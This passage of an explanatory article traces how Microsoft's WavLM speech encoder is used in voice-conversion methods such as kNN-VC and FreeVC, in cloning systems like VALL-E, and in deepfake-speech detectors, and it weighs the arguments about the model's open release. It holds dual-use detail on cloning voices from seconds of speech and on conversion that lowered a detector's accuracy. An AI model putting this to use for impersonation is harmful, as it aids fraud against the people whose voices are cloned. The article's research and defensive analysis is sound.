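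*FreeVC* (Li, Tu and Xiao, 2022) avoids the shortage by using WavLM only for the words. It trains a network to compress each WavLM vector from 1,024 numbers to 192, which leaves little room for information about the voice. During training, it also stretches or squashes the sound spectrum by up to 15%. This changes the apparent voice but not the words, so the network learns to ignore the voice. A separate encoder needs only one sentence from the target speaker to describe their voice in a single vector. Without the altered spectra, listeners' ratings of similarity to the target fell from 3.80 to 3.50 out of 5 for voices in the training data, which suggests that compression alone lets some of the source's voice through.

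Another solution is to enlarge the pool artificially. *Phoneme Hallucinator* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a generator that takes the vectors from a few seconds of speech and produces new ones for other sounds in the same voice. From three seconds of speech, it made 30,000 vectors, equivalent to ten minutes of speech, in about a second and a half. Adding them to the pool cut kNN-VC's WER from 45.9% to 5.1% and raised listeners' similarity rating from 2.48 to 2.98 out of 4, ahead of FreeVC's 2.62. As the number of generated vectors grew, the words became clearer but the likeness to the target declined slightly, because a larger pool also contains closer matches to the source speaker's voice.

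FreeVC's EER was 35.6% in this test but 8.97% in the original kNN-VC experiment, even though both tests used the same kind of verifier. EERs from different conversion papers are therefore not comparable.

### Linear maps and optimal transport

A third group of methods computes a rule for moving source vectors into the target's region of WavLM's space. In LinearVC, Kamper and colleagues used nearest neighbours only to pair source frames X with target frames Y. They then found the matrix W that minimises

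‖Y − XW‖²

and converted new speech by multiplying its vectors by W. With 2.7 minutes of target speech, listeners rated the results about the same as kNN-VC's for naturalness and similarity.

When the researchers allowed W only to rotate or reflect the vectors, the EER was 27.7%, close to the 31.8% they got without restrictions. Adding one fixed shift to every vector gave 7.7%. The words stayed intelligible in all these versions. Changing the speaker in WavLM's space is therefore largely a rotation, which suggests that words and voice occupy different directions.

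LinearVC still needs a fair amount of speech. Its matrix maps between vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it has about a million entries, and ten seconds of speech give only 500 pairs of frames, too few to determine them. When Tanabu and colleagues trained LinearVC on sentences of two to three seconds, its WER was 12.2% with ten sentences (roughly 1,000 to 1,500 frames) and 3.7% with twenty.

Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, offers rules with fewer numbers to estimate. Asadulaev, Korst and colleagues (2024) applied it to WavLM vectors in *Optimal Transport Maps are Good Voice Converters*. Selitskiy and Kocharekar used optimal transport to match individual frames and found no clear difference from kNN-VC in word error rate when both methods averaged a moderate number of neighbours.

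Lobashev and colleagues had more success by matching overall statistics instead of frames. Their method, MKL-VC, sorts the 1,024 numbers by how much they vary, splits them into pairs, and treats each pair as normally distributed. For a single number, the rule would be

T(x) = μ₂ + (σ₂ / σ₁)(x − μ₁),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the source's mean and standard deviation, and μ₂ and σ₂ the target's. A few seconds of speech are enough to estimate these. With one target sentence, usually of five to ten seconds, the WER was 8.1% against kNN-VC's 32.3%.

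*Shared-State Local Translations for Training-Free Voice Conversion* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) simplified the rule further. Its method, StateVC, sorts the frames of both recordings into at most four shared groups and computes the average difference between the speakers in each. It then shifts every source frame by a blend of these differences, weighted by how likely the frame is to belong to each group. The researchers tested it on 7,800 pairs of recordings, with one target sentence per pair, and asked 20 listeners to rate 40 of the pairs.

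| One target sentence | WER | Verifier similarity | Naturalness (of 5) | Listener similarity (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearVC | 47.65% | 0.975 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| kNN-VC | 37.50% | 0.970 | 2.85 | 2.20 |
| MKL-VC | 8.22% | 0.946 | 3.10 | 2.45 |
| StateVC | 8.01% | 0.951 | 3.55 | 2.75 |
| FreeVC | 8.82% | 0.947 | 3.80 | 2.60 |

The verifier scored LinearVC and kNN-VC highest, but listeners rated them the lowest of these five systems for similarity. Verifier scores can therefore conflict with listeners' judgments of cloned voices as well as natural ones.

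Conversion in WavLM's space can also make fake speech harder to detect. Selitskiy and Kocharekar used their transport method to move 1,000 synthetic recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a standard test for detectors, towards real recordings. They then tested the AASIST detector, where a higher EER means more failures. Its EER was 11.1% on the converted recordings, compared with 2.6% on one of the strongest attacks already in the collection.

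### A network that imitates the matching

In *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space*, Selitskiy and Millard (2026) trained a 13-million-parameter network to reproduce kNN-VC's output. During training, kNN-VC could use up to ten sentences from the target speaker, while the network received only four seconds of separate speech from the same speaker. This was meant to teach the network what a large pool of the speaker's speech would have supplied.

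The technique is flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which to move a point from a start to an end. Here the start x₀ is a source vector and the end x₁ is kNN-VC's replacement for it. The network sees noisy points along the line between them and, in the simplest versions, learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. For one-step conversion, the program adds the predicted difference v to the source vector:

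ŷ = x₀ + v(x₀, z),

where z is the target recording.

In the test, plain kNN-VC had a word error rate (WER) of 50% and a similarity to the target of 0.48. The one-step networks had a WER of 23% and similarities of 0.29 to 0.30. Two real recordings of the same person have a similarity of about 0.7.

The 50% is far from the 7.36% of 2023, and the amount of target speech probably explains most of the difference. Selitskiy and Millard do not give the length of their target recordings, but they describe using a single utterance. Other tests with one short recording also gave kNN-VC high error rates:

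| Test | Target speech | kNN-VC WER | FreeVC WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baas and colleagues | about 8 minutes | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Kamper and colleagues | 2.7 minutes | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Lobashev and colleagues | one sentence, usually 5–10 seconds | 32.3% | 9.1% |
| Qu and colleagues | one sentence | 37.5% | 8.8% |
| Shan and colleagues | 3 seconds | 45.9% | 5.4% |
| Selitskiy and Millard | apparently one sentence | 50% | 24% |

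Target length cannot fully explain the high error rates, since FreeVC performs well with short recordings in other tests but had a WER of 24% in this one. Another factor, perhaps the choice of recordings or the method of comparing transcripts, must have raised the error rates of all the systems.

The networks' lower WER came with weaker conversion. Their one-step output scored 0.55 for similarity to the source speaker and 0.29 to 0.30 for similarity to the target, while kNN-VC's output scored 0.18 for the source and 0.48 for the target. A program that changed a recording less would naturally keep its words clearer, so the comparison does not show that the networks are better voice converters. Selitskiy and Millard did not run a listening test.

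The similarity scores also need some caution because the verifier is built on WavLM Large. It may be unusually sensitive to the features that kNN-VC copies directly from the target's WavLM vectors, which would inflate kNN-VC's score. The experiment did not test this inference. Any such bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because kNN-VC also scored above FreeVC with verifiers that don't use WavLM in tests by Baas, Kamper, Lobashev, Qu and their colleagues.

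### Would another encoder work as well?

All these experiments use WavLM, so they show that its vectors are sufficient for conversion but not that they are necessary. A direct test would be to replace WavLM with HuBERT or another encoder in kNN-VC and train a vocoder for each. None of these studies ran this test, and Kamper and colleagues left other encoders to future work.

*Investigating self-supervised features for expressive, multilingual voice conversion* (2025) provides the nearest comparison, testing WavLM, HuBERT and Whisper as the source of the words in one trained system. A separate speaker encoder supplies the target's voice in that system, so the comparison cannot show whether frames from an encoder other than WavLM hold enough of the voice for kNN-VC. In *The Voice on the Line*, WavLM outperformed HuBERT on overlapping speech, not voice conversion.

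There are some reasons to expect the choice of WavLM to matter. *kNN Retrieval for Simple and Effective Zero-Shot Multi-speaker Text-to-Speech* (2024), which applies the same matching to speech generated from text, uses WavLM because its vectors allow good reconstruction of the sound. Lobashev and colleagues warn that MKL-VC relies on specific properties of WavLM's vectors, which researchers would have to check again for any new encoder. But the reason Baas and colleagues gave for choosing WavLM, that its vectors for the same speech sound are close together, also applies to other self-supervised encoders.

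Convenience has probably helped keep WavLM in use. Baas et al. released their vocoder, which accepts only vectors from layer 6 of WavLM Large, and Shan et al., Tanabu et al. and Qu et al. all reused it. Anyone who switched encoders would have to train a new vocoder.

### Stuttering, other languages and anonymization

Baas and Kamper (2023), in *Voice Conversion for Stuttered Speech, Instruments, Unseen Languages and Textually Described Voices*, tested kNN-VC as an aid for people who stutter. A fluent speaker reads a text, and the program converts the reading to the voice of the person who stutters. The result is fluent because it keeps the rhythm of the reading. They converted 200 audiobook sentences, using only stuttered clips from podcasts as target speech. The EER was 46.7%, close to the ideal of 50%, against 25.6% for FreeVC. But the WER was 14.6%, more than twice FreeVC's 6.6%, possibly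 because those clips contained broken-off sounds. They also used the method to make the audio of a thesis presentation for a student who stutters, after removing by hand the stutters in the student's recordings.

kNN-VC can work across languages as well, although WavLM and the vocoder learned from English. Baas and Kamper converted speech between speakers of eight European languages. The WER rose from 21.5% for the original recordings to 33.9%, about the same as with FreeVC, and the likeness to the target was much better. Short target recordings are a greater handicap here, since the target's language may lack some of the source's sounds. When Lobashev and colleagues converted between German and French with about ten seconds of target speech, kNN-VC's WER was 96.7%, against 39.2% for MKL-VC.

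Speaker anonymisation uses conversion to hide who is talking while preserving the words. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in this task and lists two teams that used kNN-VC with WavLM. One team, from Johns Hopkins University, reported in *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024* (2024) that kNN-VC protected privacy less well than systems that turn speech into text and then synthesise new speech from the text. The team also trained a network to imitate kNN-VC, two years before Selitskiy and Millard, and found that it had the same weakness. They then added a speaker recogniser to the training and rewarded the network for making the recogniser fail.

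The weakness probably arises because matching leaves traces of the original speaker. Xinyuan and colleagues used matching to convert many people's speech to one voice, then tested whether individual frames still revealed the original speakers. The EER rose from 21.8% to 35.1%, well below the 50% expected if the frames held no information about who was speaking.

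## Open release, reuse and misuse

Researchers could build kNN-VC and its successors without training a speech encoder because Microsoft had put WavLM's weights online. Chen, Wang and colleagues released the Base and Base+ checkpoints in November 2021, a month after posting their paper, and the Large checkpoint in December. Microsoft created the Hugging Face page for WavLM Large on 13 December.

### Downloads and licence

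In August 2026, nearly five years later, Microsoft's page for WavLM Large showed 484,096 downloads in the previous month. The model is clearly still in regular use, but the count is a poor guide to the number of users. A program that fetches the weights every time a server starts can add hundreds of downloads for one user. The count also excludes copies downloaded elsewhere. Microsoft's code page links to files on Azure and Google Drive, PyTorch's audio library distributes the weights separately, and Microsoft offers Base+ in its Azure catalogue. The count can't be broken down by use either, because a laboratory testing deepfake detectors and a company cloning voices download the same file.

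WavLM's licence is not entirely clear. PyTorch's audio library describes WavLM Large as published under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, also lists the MIT License for Microsoft's unilm repository, which holds the official code. But the licence link in Microsoft's *WavLM-Base* model card leads to a different repository, UniSpeech, which also offers the WavLM checkpoints. Ecosyste.ms lists UniSpeech's licence only as "other".

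Hugging Face user subatomicseer posted a copy of UniSpeech's WavLM verifiers, *wavlm-large-sv-ckpts*, with the label CC BY-SA 3.0. That licence would oblige anyone who publishes a modified version to share it on similar terms. The label is one user's reading and does not settle what Microsoft intended. The question matters to a company that wants to sell a modified WavLM, but has little bearing on misuse, because neither licence limits what people may use the model for. The model card for WavLM Large has no warning about misuse and does not mention voice cloning.

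### WavLM's roles in cloning systems

Developers of cloning systems can use WavLM in at least four ways. Only its use as a source of input features requires WavLM to run when someone clones a voice. kNN-VC and FreeVC pass every new recording through WavLM before converting it, so neither works without it.

WavLM can also help train a speech synthesizer. The training program passes generated and real speech through WavLM, measures how the resulting vectors differ, and adjusts the synthesizer to reduce the difference. The finished synthesizer runs without WavLM. A copy of the code for Bert-VITS2, an open text-to-speech system, includes a folder of settings for WavLM Base+ (OpenI's *wavlm base plus*). The folder alone doesn't show how the system uses the model, but it is probably used for training, since a system that starts from text has no source recording to encode.

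WavLM can also help train an audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a short sequence of codes. If the codec learns both to reproduce the sound and to match WavLM's vectors, its codes carry more information about the words. A language model can then generate speech by predicting these codes. The research-paper index HyperAI lists Moshi, a spoken-dialogue system from the French laboratory Kyutai, among the code repositories that mention WavLM. The most likely reason is that WavLM helped train Moshi's codec, though a mention in code is weak evidence of any particular use.

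Developers also use WavLM to score clones, and Microsoft released ready-made verifiers for this. The sample code for one of them on Hugging Face treats two recordings as different speakers if their similarity is below 0.86, with a note that the best threshold depends on the data. ClonEval counts scores above 0.7 as effective cloning. If ClonEval used the same verifier, it would count a clone that scored 0.75 as effective, while the sample code would classify it as a different speaker.

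Some of the best-known cloning systems can produce speech without WavLM, so their users do not have to download it. One is Qwen3-TTS, an open system from Alibaba. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, used it to clone his own voice from 28 seconds of a conference talk, as he describes in the blog post *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS* (2026). Qwen3-TTS has its own speaker encoder, which summarises a voice in 2,048 numbers, and Ronacher's code loads only Qwen's models. This does not rule out a role for WavLM in training Qwen3-TTS.

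### VALL-E and VALL-E 2

Microsoft's own voice-cloning system, VALL-E, also works without WavLM. It copies a voice from a three-second sample and speaks any text in that voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E about a year after WavLM's release. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors had worked on WavLM.

The system begins with EnCodec, an existing audio codec that divides sound into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes. Each code is one of 1,024 possible values, so a three-second sample becomes 225 × 8 = 1,800 codes. The first code in a frame carries the most information about the sound, and each later code adds detail. One language model predicts the first code of every frame in order, and a second model fills in the other seven. Together they compute

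p(C | x, P) = p(c₁ | x, P₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, P) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, P),

where x is the text as a sequence of speech sounds, P the codes of the sample, P₁ the first code of each of its frames, and cⱼ the sequence of j-th codes in the new speech. EnCodec's decoder then turns the codes into sound. The sample matters most at the start. When Wang and colleagues withheld it from the first model, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

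The VALL-E paper uses WavLM only to measure how similar a cloned voice is to the real speaker's. On audiobook speech, the WavLM verifier's similarity scores were 0.580 for VALL-E, 0.337 for the older open system YourTTS, and 0.754 for pairs of real recordings of one person. Listeners rated the three at 4.38, 3.45 and 4.5 out of 5. Both measures put them in the same order, but VALL-E came almost 90% of the way from YourTTS to real speech in the listeners' ratings and less than 60% of the way in the verifier's scores. The listening test was small, with 40 speakers and six raters, but it suggests that a clone can sound close to the real person and still score clearly lower than a real recording on a verifier.

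Wang and colleagues warned that people might use VALL-E to fool voice identification or impersonate someone. They proposed building a detector for its output and promised to follow Microsoft's AI principles in further work. They did not say in the paper that they had decided to withhold the model.

The statement on VALL-E's successor was more explicit. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) called the system "purely a research project" and wrote that they had no plans to put it in a product or expand public access. Six of the nine authors had worked on WavLM. The team reported that VALL-E 2 matched or exceeded real recordings on two test collections in accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. In their experiments, they assumed that the target speaker consents, and they wrote that a system for real-world use should include a way to confirm consent and a detector for synthetic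 speech. The statement about access appears beside a list of possible misuses but does not explicitly give misuse as the reason.

Microsoft thus released the encoder without a warning but withheld the later cloning system, including its weights. Other groups could still use the method, and Chen, Liu and colleagues list several systems that followed VALL-E's approach. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open cloning systems, including six that, like VALL-E, generate speech codes one after another.

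### Detecting clones with WavLM

WavLM's main defensive use is detecting synthetic speech. Much of the evidence comes from ASVspoof 5, a 2024 competition whose recordings include real speech, synthetic speech and converted voices. Its rules barred encoders trained on certain audiobook collections, so entrants could use WavLM Base but not WavLM Large.

In *WavLM model ensemble for audio deepfake detection*, Combei, Stan and colleagues (2024) first compared ten kinds of pretrained features that the rules allowed. They froze each network, averaged its vectors over a recording, and trained a simple linear classifier to separate real speech from fake. They also tested two encoders that the rules excluded. The table shows some of the results on 27,000 development recordings.

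| Features | Parameters | EER |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker verifier | 6 million | 28.23% |
| HuBERT | 95 million | 16.47% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 94 million | 13.33% |
| WavLM Base | 94 million | 9.93% |
| WavLM Large (excluded) | 300 million | 6.67% |
| XLS-R 2B (excluded) | 2 billion | 0.96% |

WavLM Base had the lowest error of the ten permitted networks. It was trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks as wav2vec 2.0 Base and is about the same size, so its advantage probably comes from its training method. But XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on nearly half a million hours of speech, did far better than WavLM Large, so on this evidence a defender free to choose any encoder would not choose WavLM.

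Combei and colleagues then retrained WavLM Base for detection and combined four versions of it. Their combined EER was 0.72% on the development recordings, 6.56% on a preliminary test set and 17.08% on the final one, which had about 681,000 recordings. A detector can therefore be almost perfect on one collection and still make many mistakes on another.

Training on more varied sound seems to help. *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (Stourbe, Miara and colleagues, 2024) used the same WavLM Base and combined three retrained detectors to reach an EER of 3.42% on the final set. On the team's own development recordings, a single retrained detector had an EER of 6.41%. Adding noise and echoes to the training recordings reduced this to 3.37%, and adding audio compression brought it to 2.18%.

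Speech from YourTTS was the hardest for their combined system to detect, with an EER of 12.0% overall and 25.3% after one kind of compression. VALL-E had easily beaten YourTTS on similarity to the speaker, so a clone can be hard to detect without being an especially close imitation. Codecs that remove high frequencies also made detection harder, which matters for telephone calls.

#### Which layers reveal a fake

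Two studies from late 2026 examined how much a detector can learn from WavLM without retraining it. Mallat, Panariello and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer of a frozen WavLM Base (*Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, October 2026). The eleventh of its twelve Transformer layers did best, with an EER of 6.07% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation recordings, compared with 8.08% for all layers together. They also tried all 8,191 combinations of layers. The best combination they report for the evaluation recordings used five layers and had an EER of 6.1%, no better than the eleventh layer alone. Another set of five layers did slightly better on the development recordings but had an EER of 7.25% on the evaluation recordings.

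To explain the pattern, they compared each layer's vectors with 17 measurements of the sound. The vectors were most strongly linked to the overall shape of the spectrum around layer 7. Their link to voice quality, such as tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, grew stronger up to the last layer. Synthesizers often distort these irregularities, which may be why later layers are good at detecting fakes. But for three text-to-speech systems, including YourTTS, the later layers did worse than the middle ones, with equal error rates above about 30%.

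Mallat and colleagues also reported EERs above 20% at every layer for seven kinds of fake that attackers had altered to avoid detection or to pass speaker verification. They took this as a fundamental limitation of detectors that look for traces of synthesis. However, Stourbe and colleagues' retrained WavLM detectors had EERs of only 1.2% to 4.1% on the same seven kinds, which contradicts that view. The high error rates probably came from using frozen vectors with a simple classifier.

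The overall figure of 6.07% also needs checking. The evaluation set has sixteen kinds of fake. If each has a similar number of recordings, missing more than 20% of the fakes in each of seven kinds would put the overall miss rate near 9%, even if the detector caught every fake of the other nine kinds.

#### Learning only from real speech

Detectors usually learn from examples of fakes, so new cloning systems can catch them out. Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, tried to avoid this problem in November by building a detector from real speech alone. They passed 2,580 real recordings through a frozen WavLM Base+ and averaged the frames of each recording at four layers. For a new recording with the vector z, the detector computes its distance from real speech at each layer:

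d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the average vector of the real recordings and Σ their covariance, which describes how they vary. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where real speech varies little. The detector puts the four distances on a common scale and averages them, and a high average suggests a fake.

On ASVspoof 2019, this detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.45%, close to the 7.86% of a WavLM detector trained on both real and fake speech. On the 2021 edition, which had different synthesizers and compressed audio, its EER rose to 22.12%, compared with 14.94% for the detector trained on both. Resetting the threshold with unlabelled recordings from the 2021 edition did not solve the problem. The real speech also differed from that in the 2019 edition, so an unusual recording was no longer good evidence of a fake.

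Even the lowest of these error rates would cause problems in daily use. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 calls, of which 100 use cloned voices, with a detector that misses 3.42% of fakes and flags 3.42% of real callers. It would catch about 97 of the fakes but also flag about 3,400 real customers. A stricter threshold for flagging calls would flag fewer customers but miss more clones. When Niekurzak and colleagues allowed their detector to flag only 1% of real recordings in the 2019 collection, it caught 69% of the fakes.

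### Evidence of fraud

According to a group campaigning for legal rights over one's voice, 28% of UK adults believe that criminals have tried to deceive them with cloned voices. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) reports the figure, and a study commissioned by Starling Bank gave a similar one. These figures show how widespread the concern is, but they measure belief rather than confirmed cases or money lost. A person who receives a suspicious call may be unable to tell a cloned voice from an impersonator or a bad line.

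Neither figure comes with a documented case that names WavLM or kNN-VC. Surveys like these could not show whether WavLM was used in a fraud, because victims hear only the finished voice. Linking a scam to a particular model would take other evidence, such as files from the fraudster's computer.

Tests of current systems give a better idea of what a fraudster could do. Jin and colleagues found that a clone's similarity to the speaker rose quickly until the sample reached about 8 to 12 seconds, then levelled off. When the 18 systems read scripts from real robocalls, they made somewhat more word errors than on ordinary sentences, and the emotion in the voice matched the text less well. That mismatch is a weakness in a scam that relies on sounding frightened or urgent, but the researchers did not test whether a listener on the telephone would notice it. Ronacher thought his clone, made from an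 imperfect recording, could easily deceive a grandparent on a poor line.

### Arguments about the release

The argument for releasing WavLM is that it is a general research tool. It produces no speech, its developers designed it for tasks such as transcription and diarization, and researchers have used it to detect fake speech. Withholding it would have denied researchers a useful encoder. Anyone who wanted to clone a voice could still have used YourTTS, whose weights were public by the time Microsoft tested VALL-E against it.

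The argument against open release is that WavLM's inability to produce speech by itself is a weak safeguard. Baas and colleagues had to train only a vocoder to turn it into a voice converter, because Microsoft had already paid for the far more expensive step of training the encoder. Once Baas and colleagues released the vocoder, anyone with a consumer graphics card and a few minutes of a person's speech could convert a recording into that person's voice. WavLM's release also helped defenders less if they could have used XLS-R instead.

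The disagreement depends largely on what people would have used without WavLM. HuBERT, its closest relative, might have worked in kNN-VC, but nobody has compared the two there. Developers can build strong systems for cloning voices from text that run without WavLM, as VALL-E and Qwen3-TTS show. The release therefore probably mattered most to voice conversion research, where later methods reused both the encoder and the vocoder, and less to fraud. A criminal with a few seconds of someone's speech would get clearer words from a current text-to-speech system than from kNN-VC, which makes many word errors with samples that short.

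Microsoft could have restricted the release without keeping WavLM secret, for example by giving the weights only to researchers who applied or by adding a licence that forbids impersonation. Either restriction would have been easier to enforce in 2021 than now. Copies are now on several sites and in other projects, so removing WavLM from Microsoft's own pages would inconvenience new researchers more than anyone who already has the files.
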